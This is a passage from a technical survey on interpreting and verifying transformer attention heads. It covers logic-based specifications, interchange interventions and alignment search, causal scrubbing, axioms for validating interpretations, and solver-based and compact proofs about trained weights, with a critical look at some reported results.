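| http :// twitter . com | true | false | false |
| twitter users like http :// video . com | true | false | true |

The last column corresponds to the summary, since it requires only that no "twitter" has occurred since the "://". A head would have to favour the nearest match to follow it. Friedman and colleagues' experiment with added words helps choose between the formulas, because they put the distractors at the very beginning, before the key. The "since" formula predicts that this changes nothing, but they found suppression, as the formula with ¬P predicts. The result is an average over first-layer features, so it supports ¬P as the usual form of an absence rule but doesn't settle the case of "twitter".

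The translation is less direct beyond the first layer, where an input feature no longer corresponds to a token and each atom needs its own description. Friedman and colleagues suggest building these descriptions from the rules of earlier layers, which would produce longer and longer rules. In a model like GPT-2, the descriptions would also be incomplete because they leave out the feed-forward layers.

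The extraction method can miss features even in the first layer because it assumes that the feature that attracts a head's attention is also the one whose value matters. Friedman and colleagues give the counterexample of an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head attends to that token because of its position, but its output depends on the word's meaning. A search that starts from the highest value scores will find the adjectives but may miss the role of position. A Python program can describe such an attention pattern in one line, but it would predict the same weights whether or not the token was an adjective.

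## Testing a specification by intervening on the network

A program that predicts a head's attention pattern exactly does not show whether the rest of the model uses what the head reads, or whether another head supplies the same information. Researchers test this by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the specification predicts. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention patterns with patterns generated by programs. A more demanding test treats every step of a program as a variable, changes its value inside the network, and compares the network's new output with the program's.

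### A program as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the inputs or from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. B-RASP programs fit this format directly because each line computes truth values from the lines before it.

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, turn a B-RASP program into a causal model and look for its variables in a trained transformer. The task is binary increment. The model reads an n-bit number, highest bit first, then a # sign, and has to write the next number. After 0101 (five) it should write 0110 (six), and after all ones it should write all zeros. For output bit k, the program has three variables:

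$$B_k = b_k, \qquad C_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad Y_k = B_k \oplus C_k$$

B is the input bit that the program retrieves. C is the carry, which is 1 if all lower bits are 1. Y is the output, and ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The last bit has no lower bits, so its carry is always 1 and it always flips.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The investigator runs the source, records the value of one variable, and then runs the base with that value in place of its own. With 0101 as the base and 1011 as the source, swapping the carry for bit 2 gives:

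| | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's carry | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The base and source inputs both give the output 1, but the program predicts 0 after the swap. Leaving the network alone, or copying its whole internal state from the source, would give 1. If the network stores the carry separately from the bit and combines them later, swapping only the carry should give 0.

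Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output matches the program's prediction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of a pretrained Llama model, uses the same measure.

### Finding a variable in the network

To swap the carry in a real network, an investigator has to know where it is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the smaller model's variables are in the larger one. Locating them requires an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the larger model to each variable.

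A variable may also be spread over many coordinates of a vector. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a direction r, a vector of length 1, and swaps only the part of the network's state that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h_b + r\,(r \cdot h_s - r \cdot h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states at the same place in the base run and the source run. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts r until the swaps produce the program's predictions as often as possible. In practice the search learns a rotation of the whole space, and r is the first rotated axis. The investigator then measures accuracy on pairs that the search did not use.

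Lu and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers with softmax attention, two layers, two heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. They searched after the attention step and after the feed-forward network (MLP) in each layer. According to their reading of the program, the retrieved bit should appear after an attention step, and the carry and the output should appear after an MLP.

### The increment experiment

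For lengths up to 16 bits, Lu and colleagues listed every possible input and trained on half of them. For 20 and 24 bits they sampled 50,000 inputs and used half for training. With five random seeds per length, the transformers reached a test accuracy of 1.00 at every length. The interventions on the 16-bit models had these average accuracies:

| Place of the swap | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output |
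|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 attention | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After layer 1 MLP | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| After layer 2 attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After layer 2 MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

Each of the three variables scores highest at a place of the predicted type, and they appear in the order the program computes them. At 24 bits, their best scores are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96.

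Lu and colleagues ran several controls to check whether the search would succeed with any program. When they replaced the XOR with "and" or "or", the output's score fell to 0.52 and 0.54. With the correct program and an untrained network, all three scores were about 0.50. They also tried the directions found by linear probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from the network's state. The probes identified every variable with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along their directions scored only 0.68 to 0.82. So a variable can be easy to read from a direction even if swapping along that direction doesn't have the predicted effect.

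They repeated the search throughout training. The 16-bit model memorised its training inputs by about step 1,800 but did not solve unseen ones reliably until about step 18,600. The lowest of the three scores stayed below 0.6 until around step 12,500. The bit's score then rose first, centred on step 14,500, then the carry's around 16,000 and the output's around 17,200. The total size of the weights had been shrinking gradually since thousands of steps earlier, so it did not show when the program's variables appeared. Part of the link between the scores and generalisation is automatic, though, because a network that gets unseen inputs wrong will also fail many swaps that involve them.

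Lu and colleagues call the procedure verification, but in the sense used here it is a test, because it uses a sample of 1,000 held-out pairs for each variable, place and position. Only the answers are checked exhaustively, and only for lengths up to 16 bits, where the training and test sets together contain every input.

### Heads, carries and rare inputs

The swaps act on the sum of a layer's input and its attention output, which includes the contributions of both heads. A high score for the retrieved bit would therefore show that the bit is present after the first attention step, but not which head added it.

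If one head does this, it has to read the token exactly n positions back, because the model predicts output bit k one position before that bit appears. The head's specification in past temporal logic is then short, with n copies of Y followed by the marker v. (The program's offset is n + 1 because it counts from the output bit's own position.) An investigator could test this specification by comparing it with the head's attention pattern and then swapping only that head's output, but the published results include neither test.

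Lu and colleagues call the carry a pointwise operation that the MLP computes. But an MLP processes one position at a time, and the carry for the top bit depends on all the lower bits, so attention must first bring that information to the position. A head could do this by spreading its weight evenly over the lower bits, so that the average is 1 only if all of them are ones. It could also attend to a 0 among them, with the carry treated as 1 if there is none. Both methods give the same carry on every input, so swapping the carry cannot show which attention pattern the model uses.

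Long carries are also rare. For any input length, the carry into the top bit is 1 for only two inputs: all ones, and 0 followed by all ones. Every pair that tests this carry must include one of them, so the search and the held-out test use the same two inputs. The carry into the last bit is always 1, so no pair can test it, although Lu and colleagues define their score as an average over all positions.

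At 24 bits, the carry into any of the top four bits is 1 only if the input ends in at least 20 ones. About one random string in a million does, so a sample of 50,000 contains 0.05 such strings on average. The score of 0.95 for the 24-bit carry therefore cannot cover those positions, unless Lu and colleagues constructed such inputs separately, which they do not mention. The perfect test accuracy does not show that the model handles these carries either, because a model that failed on all of them would almost certainly still get 100%.

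### Scores that do not fit the procedure

Lu and colleagues sample only pairs whose values for the tested variable differ. An XOR changes whenever exactly one of its inputs does, so the correct answer after every swap is the opposite of the base's answer. The tests never include a swap that should leave the answer unchanged. Such a swap would reveal whether a direction also transmits something else. Because the correct answer always changes, a swap with no effect on a correct network scores 0, not the 0.5 they treat as chance.

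Several of the reported scores conflict with the procedure they describe:

| Test on 16-bit models | Reported | Implied by the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Output, after layer 1 attention | 0.52 | about 0.90 or more |
| Output, with "or" in place of XOR | 0.54 | more than 0.90 |
| Carry, after layer 2 MLP | 0.92 | at most 0.75 |

The first conflict arises because carries are rare. On random 16-bit inputs, the carry is 1 at an eighth of positions on average, so the output usually equals the retrieved bit. The direction that scored 0.98 for the bit after layer 1 attention would therefore score about 0.90 for the output at the same place. The search includes that direction, so its result should score at least as high.

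For the same reason, "or" is a weak control. It differs from XOR only when the bit and the carry are both 1, which happens at one position in 16. A network that follows the correct program should still match more than 90% of the "or" program's predictions.

The third conflict follows from the swap formula. After the last layer, only a linear readout remains, which compares weighted sums of the vector's coordinates. Suppose one input has bit 0 and carry 0, and another has bit 1 and carry 1. Both have the output 0, and exchanging their carries should change both outputs to 1. But the formula adds a vector to one state and subtracts the same vector from the other, so if the exchange pushes one output towards 1, it pushes the other away. The same problem occurs when both outputs are 1 and should change to 0. These two kinds of pairs make up half of all pairs in the carry test, and at most half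 of their swaps can succeed, so the score cannot exceed 0.75, apart from any effect of a final normalisation step.

The scores for the bit and the carry are also puzzling, because they stay at exactly 0.98 and 0.96 under the wrong programs. Lu and colleagues say this is because only the output's rule has changed. But their accuracy measure compares the network's answer with the program's final output, which depends on the output's rule in all three tests. For example, if "and" replaces XOR and the carry is 0, the program predicts 0 whatever the bit is.

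Different sampling could explain part of this. If half of the sampled carries were 1, the first score in the table would be close to 0.5, as reported. But the "or" control would still score about 0.8, and the limit would still be 0.75. Unless the paper leaves out part of the procedure, these figures cannot all be right. The study shows clearly how to turn a program into interventions, but it is weak evidence that the trained network follows the program.

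### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Even with consistent figures, a high score could reflect the search more than the network, because the search picks whatever direction makes the swaps succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an investigator allows any invertible map of the network's states, instead of only a rotation, some map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that produces it.

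The map in such a proof can work like a lookup table. If every input has its own internal state, the state identifies the input, so the map can look up the value of any variable in any algorithm. After the swap, the map can return a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. This works even if the network never computed the variable.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy in an untrained network. On the name-completion task from GPT-2 small ("Anna and Tom sat down ..."), they reached 100% in untrained Pythia language models. They also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, however, accuracy stayed at about 50%, apparently because the maps were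 too small.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached a perfect score only late in training, roughly as the model's own performance improved, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

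*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), co-written by developers of the method, treats the choice of permitted maps as part of deciding what counts as evidence. It notes that researchers knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain them. This suggests that excluding non-linear maps loses little, but the evidence comes only from known cases, and investigators who search mainly with linear maps will mostly find linear variables.

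Another safeguard is to test on inputs that differ more from those used in the search. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps scored poorly. For binary increment, a similar test would hold out all inputs with long carries instead of a random selection of pairs.

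Lu and colleagues use rotations and held-out pairs, so the theorem about arbitrary maps does not apply to their search. The later *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to their search because it shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. This can happen if one direction separates the inputs by some property and another, unrelated direction controls the output.

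Invented numbers illustrate their thought experiment. Suppose one coordinate of a model's state is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but no later layer reads it. The other coordinate determines the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. "The man" has the state (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5), so both correctly get "is". An investigator then takes the state for "the man" and replaces its component along the diagonal between the two coordinates with the component from "the woman". This adds (1, 1) to the state, which becomes (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

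Sutter and colleagues found this false connection between gender and number in Pythia-1B. They also found a carry for two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a free linear map on two dimensions to the usual rotation, after rotations alone had failed. Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use these dimensions, but it is not proof. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

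Researchers disagree about what such cases show. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is misleading if it works through directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation can lie partly along such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the problem to combining two causally unrelated directions.

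They prove a version of their theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, so the increment study could have the same problem. The XOR gives it some protection, because changing the carry from 0 to 1 has to raise the output if the bit is 0 and lower it if the bit is 1. A direction that always pushes the output towards 1 would therefore succeed only about half the time. A direct check would be to remove the carry direction and see whether the network still increments correctly. Lu and colleagues varied the numbers of layers and heads, the weight decay and the number of dimensions swapped, but do not report this check.

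### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Interchange interventions change the variable named in a specification. In causal scrubbing, the investigator instead replaces everything that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with values from unrelated text, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop much.

The researchers who developed the method tested it on two induction heads in a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160 on examples ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text and the rest of the model received the real one. A hypothesis recovers 100% of the difference if scrubbing leaves the loss at 0.160, and 0% if scrubbing raises it to 0.213.

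The naive hypothesis is the standard account of an induction head. A head's queries depend only on the current token, its keys only on what a previous-token head in the first layer has copied, and its values only on the token at the position it reads. The researchers tested these claims separately and together, then relaxed them:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
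| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also includes the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys may also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unchanged for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three first-layer heads read only their own position, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the figure for all three is within two percentage points of the product of the separate figures. For the naive hypothesis, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, so three partial descriptions that each look tolerable can combine into a poor one.

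The fourth hypothesis recovers the most loss but specifies little about what the unchanged heads do, and the last one is more specific. Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token anywhere in the text. In the first layer, a copy of a token provides the same information as the token itself, so the researchers could treat these heads as if they attended to their own position. That description gets the attention patterns wrong but preserves most of the information the induction heads use in their queries. It would have failed a test based on overlap between attention patterns.

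The naive hypothesis corresponds to the temporal formula for an induction head, (¬Y*e*) S (Y*e* ∧ *v*), where *e* marks tokens identical to the current one. Since it recovers only 35%, the formula is at best a partial description of what these heads respond to. The gain from using three tokens is consistent with the heads responding more strongly when a longer phrase repeats, as in X A B … X A. To capture this, the formula could add an atom *e′* for tokens identical to the one before the reading position, and replace Y*e* with Y*e* ∧ YY*e′*.

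However, causal scrubbing did not test any such formula. The experiments show which tokens and heads supply the information, but they don't restrict how the induction heads combine it. A head that matched tokens by meaning instead of identity could pass the same tests. The percentages also apply only to the selected examples, where the researchers expected induction to matter.

### Axioms for a complete interpretation

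Both methods test a description by the network's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* argues that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked, and proposes four axioms for comparing a network with a program step by step. The approach comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that replaces exact values with simpler approximate ones.

Suppose an investigator divides a network t into components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a program h into matching components $h_1, \dots, h_n$. An abstraction function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's vectors after step i into the program's symbols, and a concretisation function $\gamma_i$ translates the symbols back into vectors. Writing $t_{1..i}$ for the first i components in sequence, the axioms are:

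| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{1..i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{1..i-1}(x)))))$ |

The equivalence axioms require the program to predict the network's internal state. The replaceability axioms require the network to give the same answer when the program performs part of its computation. The prefix versions run the program from the beginning, so they also catch errors that accumulate from one component to the next. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The investigator estimates ε from a sample, so this is also a form of testing.

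The main example is the small transformer that decides whether some assignment of truth values makes a ten-clause logical formula true. Its first layer has a single head, which makes the attention pattern easy to specify. At the second literal of each clause, the head attends mainly to that literal and the one before it, or *v* ∨ Y*v* in the notation of temporal logic. Under the proposed interpretation, the first block (this head and an MLP) parses the text into clauses.

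To test this, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* constructs a standard vector for each possible clause by running the block with attention restricted to the clause's two literals. Comparing the network's real vectors with these standard vectors identified every clause correctly in all 80,000 test formulas, which gives an upper bound on ε of about 0.00004 at 95% confidence. This comparison ignores the order of the two literals, which doesn't affect the formula's meaning. If order counts, ε rises to 0.849.

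Replacing the block's real output with the standard vectors changed the final answer for at most about 4.2% of formulas. The replacement omits attention to other clauses and uses an average vector for the final ":" token, so the figure combines the effects of both simplifications. This directly tests whether a simple attention rule preserves what is needed for the final answer, although it replaces the whole block and not the head alone.

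Attention patterns are much less informative in the second block. Its four heads focus on the second literals, where the clause information is, but the attention output's own effect on the answer varies little from formula to formula. The answer depends on 34 neurons in the MLP. Each tends to respond to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and strong activity in any one makes the model answer "satisfiable". A specification of these heads' attention patterns could describe where the block gets its information, but not how it computes the answer.

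*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* compares two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists assignments and predicts that a neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can express exceptions. The values of ε for this component are:

| Description of the neurons | Equivalence | Replaceability | Replaceability without amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
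| Simple lists | 0.309 | 0.003 | 0.135 |
| Decision trees | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.249 |

The lists are worse at predicting which neurons are active but better at preserving the model's answers. An investigator who tested only outputs would therefore choose the less accurate description of the network's internal state. Interchange intervention accuracy has the same weakness, because it compares only outputs.

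The last column shows how strongly the result depends on the concretisation function. The abstraction function counts a neuron as active if its value exceeds 0.5, but the concretisation function gives active neurons a value of 2. Without this amplification, replacing the component changes many more answers. The investigator chooses both functions, much as a search selects an alignment map, and a favourable choice can improve the result.

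The same issue arises when *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* applies the axioms to an analysis of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The program's intermediate values are continuous, so testing them for exact equality requires some form of rounding. If two values count as equal whenever they have the same effect on later steps, the intermediate component matches perfectly in the sample, with ε at 0.0003. If the values are instead rounded to one decimal place, ε is 1. A claim that a program matches a network's internal steps must therefore specify the functions that translate between the two.

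## Proofs about trained weights

A proof about a head has to cover every input in a stated set. If the set is small, a computer can run the model on all of it. For a larger or infinite set, researchers can use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic. They write the network, the set of inputs and the negation of the claim as one formula. Any values that satisfy it are a counterexample, and if there are none, the claim holds for the whole set.

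Bollig gives the example of a small network that computes the larger of two numbers as y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. To prove that y is never smaller than x₁, the solver searches for inputs with y < x₁ and splits the problem by whether x₁ − x₂ is negative. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁. If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₂, which is larger than x₁. Neither case allows y < x₁, so checking these two cases proves the claim for all real x₁ and x₂. Within each case, the formula only adds variables, multiplies them by constants and compares the results, so it belongs to linear real arithmetic, where an algorithm can decide every formula.

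### Where attention leaves linear arithmetic

For fixed tokens, a head's attention weights can be computed directly. Proofs are harder when the vectors entering the head are unknowns that stand for many inputs at once. The query and the key then both contain unknowns, so each score contains products of unknowns. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, and the head's output multiplies unknown attention weights by unknown values. Most models also apply layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates and so adds a square root and another division.

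*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports that direct encodings of circuits in a GPT-2-sized model are intractable, because the vectors have 768 coordinates and the products make the formulas nonlinear. *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that verification is undecidable for some classes of transformers, so faster hardware would not remove the problem in general. The paper also identifies practical settings where verification is decidable.

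A solver can still help find counterexamples. Concolic testing alternates between running a network and solving for an input that would change its decision. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote a version of multi-head attention that a solver can process, and added heuristics to slow the growth of constraints in deeper models. A counterexample may exist even if such a search finds none.

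### A guaranteed weight from score gaps

For some claims about attention patterns, a short inequality can replace the solver. Suppose a head reads n positions, and the score $s_*$ of the specified position exceeds the score of each of the n − 1 rivals by at least g. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_*}$ gives

$$A_{i*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne *} e^{-(s_* - s_j)}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

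The example head from the first section, which attends from a to b, gives b a score of ln 7 and everything else a score of 0, so the gap g is ln 7 and $e^{-g}$ is 1/7. If a string of four tokens contains one b, the bound is 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7. This equals the actual weight because the other tokens all have the same score. With one b in seven tokens, the bound is 0.54. With one b in eight tokens, where the specification "more than half the weight on b's" first failed, it is exactly one half.

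The gap needed for a given weight grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. To guarantee a weight of 0.9, a head needs a gap of 3.3 for four tokens, 6.8 for a hundred and 9.1 for 1,024.

An investigator also has to prove that the gap exists on every input. In the first layer of a model without position encodings, a score depends only on the two tokens involved. The example head has three letters, so a table of nine scores covers strings of every length. In later layers, the incoming vectors depend on the rest of the text, and the investigator usually knows only that they lie in some region.

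Suppose each query and key of the example head can be off by ±0.1. The score of the b is then at least 1.846 × 0.9 = 1.66, and a rival's score is at most 2.046 × 0.1 = 0.20. The gap falls to 1.46, and the guaranteed weight for four tokens falls from 0.70 to 0.59. This calculation is pessimistic because it uses the smallest query for the b and the largest for the rivals, although both scores come from the same query. The loss is small here, but it can grow quickly when a proof combines many such estimates.

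A guaranteed minimum attention weight also limits what the head can output. If the specified position receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the output differs from that position's value vector by at most ε times the largest distance between that vector and any other value vector. The next layer therefore receives a vector from a known region, which is the kind of assumption a proof about that layer needs.

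### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. The paper uses 151 models, each with one layer, one head and no MLP or layer normalisation, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it. When a token's number goes up by 1, its attention score rises by 1.236 on average, almost regardless of the query token.

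If that average held exactly, the score-gap bound would guarantee the largest number a weight of 0.53 when all three others are smaller by 1, and 0.80 when they are smaller by 2. But a proof must use the smallest gap, not the average, and account for position. The position terms in the scores average 0.31 in size. If one such term lowered the largest number's score and another raised a competing number's score, the gap of 1.236 would shrink to about 0.62 and the guaranteed weight to 0.38. The model may still answer correctly then, so a proof of accuracy must also consider what the head copies.

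With four tokens and 64 numbers, there are about 16.8 million inputs, few enough to run them all. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with shorter ones, using the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of length:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (mean) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | about 2^47 |
| Cubic in the vocabulary size | 0.9531 | about 2^25 |
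| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | about 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.349 | about 2^21 |
| Quadratic treatment of the scores and the direct path | 0.283 | about 2^21 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because, if position is ignored, multiplying the condition for a correct answer by softmax's denominator turns it into a sum with one term per token. For the sequence 10, 3, 7, 5, this sum is the average of the sums for 10, 3, 3, 5 and 10, 7, 7, 5. If the model is right on both, it is also right on the original sequence.

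Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately, so they can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 in case A and 5 in case B, while another contributes 5 in case A and 0 in case B, give or take 0.1. The total is never below 4.9, but adding the two separate minimums gives −0.1. The averaging step adds the second part's average in each case to the first part before taking the minimum. Only the variation of 0.1 is left to bound separately, so the bound becomes 4.9. The step works because the investigators know which parts barely vary. In the models, it raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with roughly the same amount of computation.

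Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its worst possible value. This is much harsher than causal scrubbing, which measures an average effect. Almost all the variation in the table of attention scores lies along a single direction, which is about 620 times stronger than the next. But when they simplified each of the four matrices behind the table and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

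At this small scale, the quadratic proof takes about as many operations as the sub-cubic one and guarantees far less, so the trade-off is also less favourable than the growth formulas suggest. The quadratic proof would save operations only with larger vocabularies. All of these proofs also concern the model's accuracy on uniformly random inputs. They use the account of the head to bound that accuracy, and a high bound does not establish a minimum weight that the head places on the largest number.

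*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general test of explanations, in which a verifier takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. It cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

### Solver-checked circuits

Somani instead changes the architecture to make it easier for a solver. Sparsemax replaces softmax. It turns the list of scores into the nearest list of non-negative weights that sum to 1, which requires only linear arithmetic and case distinctions. It also gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. A position gets all the weight if its score leads by at least 1, however long the string is, and in the example head the b's score leads by more than 1. The MLPs use LeakyReLU, a function with two straight pieces, and a new operation called BandNorm replaces layer normalisation.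 The architecture still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values.

The claims concern circuits. A circuit keeps some of a model's components and the connections (edges) between them, and sets the contributions of all other edges to zero. Somani defines four properties, all based on which of a few candidate tokens has the highest logit:

| Property | What the solver has to establish |
|---|---|
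| Functional equivalence | On every input, the circuit chooses the same token as a reference program |
| Invariance | Inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one edge changes the choice on at least one input |
| Robustness | Changing every coordinate of the final vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice |

Somani first trained a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks, closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark and closing a bracket with the right kind of bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six, and both passed all four checks. Somani notes that running all 128 inputs would establish functional equivalence. The robustness check covers infinitely many vectors, so enumeration cannot replace it.

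The result depended on the training run. When he retrained the model with the same intended architecture, the robustness check returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. It found no wrong decisions, but the perturbations crossed a boundary between BandNorm's linear pieces, where the proof method no longer applied. A version without normalisation passed, and it needed about 66,000 logical assertions per edge for the quote task, compared with 113,000 for BandNorm. Replacing the learned queries and keys with a symbolic program reduced the number to about 31,000.

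### From a small model to the scale of GPT-2

For a larger test, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, then removed layer normalisation through further training. Removing it raised the loss on web text by only 0.0087. He looked for small circuits that made the same decisions as the reference program, but they tended to fail on a few new prompts. In the last round, a quote circuit with 17 edges got 511 of 512 new prompts right. The bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 heads.

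Somani therefore built a circuit that he could verify. He replaced the queries and keys of two heads with programs that choose where to attend based on token identity and position. He then adjusted only the value and output matrices of those heads. One head was unnecessary, which left a path of three edges: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 11 in layer 7, and from that head to the logits.

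This circuit has all four properties on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quote mark. For each prompt, the program's choice of positions is fixed and exact arithmetic reduces the circuit to a few numbers. The whole check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. An earlier encoding of the complete circuit took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, so building it for all 1,280 would take about a week.

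The robustness check likewise reduces to a formula. Let m be the lead of the right quote mark's logit, and let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights that compute the two logits from the final vector. Changing each coordinate of that vector by less than m/d cannot reverse the choice. The smallest value of m/d on the list is 0.015. Because the changes are applied after the head has written its output, the check tests the margin of the final decision, not whether the head would attend to the right position in a slightly different text.

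The edge-necessity result is similarly limited, since it applies only to the circuit. Removing any one edge makes the circuit fail on an entire class of 640 prompts. But in the full model before calibration, removing both selected heads left 1,256 of 1,280 decisions correct, because other parts of the model could do the same job.

Somani's proof shows that a symbolic attention rule can replace a head in a language model and give provably correct choices on a stated list of prompts. It does not show what the trained queries and keys did before he replaced them. Somani explicitly does not claim that the original head implemented the program, that the circuit works on other prompts, or that the model would prefer the correct quote mark to every other token in the vocabulary.

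### What a surrogate leaves unproved

When modifying the model is undesirable, Somani uses a small ReLU network, trained to reproduce a circuit's decisions, as a surrogate for the circuit. A solver then checks whether a proposed program's decisions ever differ from the surrogate's. He applied this method to two circuits from earlier research on transformers with sparse weights. For the bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate make the same decision on every abstract input in a bounded set.

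On the quote-tracking task, the program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample, the three-token input `! " !`. The circuit and the surrogate gave a single quote mark, while the program gave a double one. The program's answer looks correct for the task, so the circuit seems to be wrong. A description of a head has to reproduce such mistakes, so it can't also serve as a specification of what the head should do, which has to forbid them.

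A proof about the surrogate extends to the circuit only where the two agree. Checking that they agree on every input in a finite set requires running the circuit on all of them, and those runs could be used to compare the program with the circuit directly. The circuit may still differ from the surrogate on inputs outside the set. Even perfect agreement shows only that the two make the same decisions, not which positions the circuit's heads attend to.

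### Heads that convert exactly into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train models that can be converted into Python, so there is no gap between a head and its description. Each position stores a fixed set of named variables, such as its token and its position number. Training selects one variable as a head's query, one as its key and one as its value. The head also learns a table that assigns one key value to each query value. It attends to the closest position that has the assigned key value, or to the first token if there is none.

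Training needs gradual changes, so the model starts with a mixture of options for each of these choices and sharpens it over time. At the end, it keeps only the most likely option for each, and every head becomes a few lines of code with the same four parts as the temporal-logic specifications described earlier.

One such model learned a task much like the B-RASP example with letters and digits. Given a1b2b2a, for example, it has to output 1. The model has two layers with one head each and made no errors on the test set. The first head copies the preceding token, and the second follows the induction rule, which can be read directly from the model in this case.

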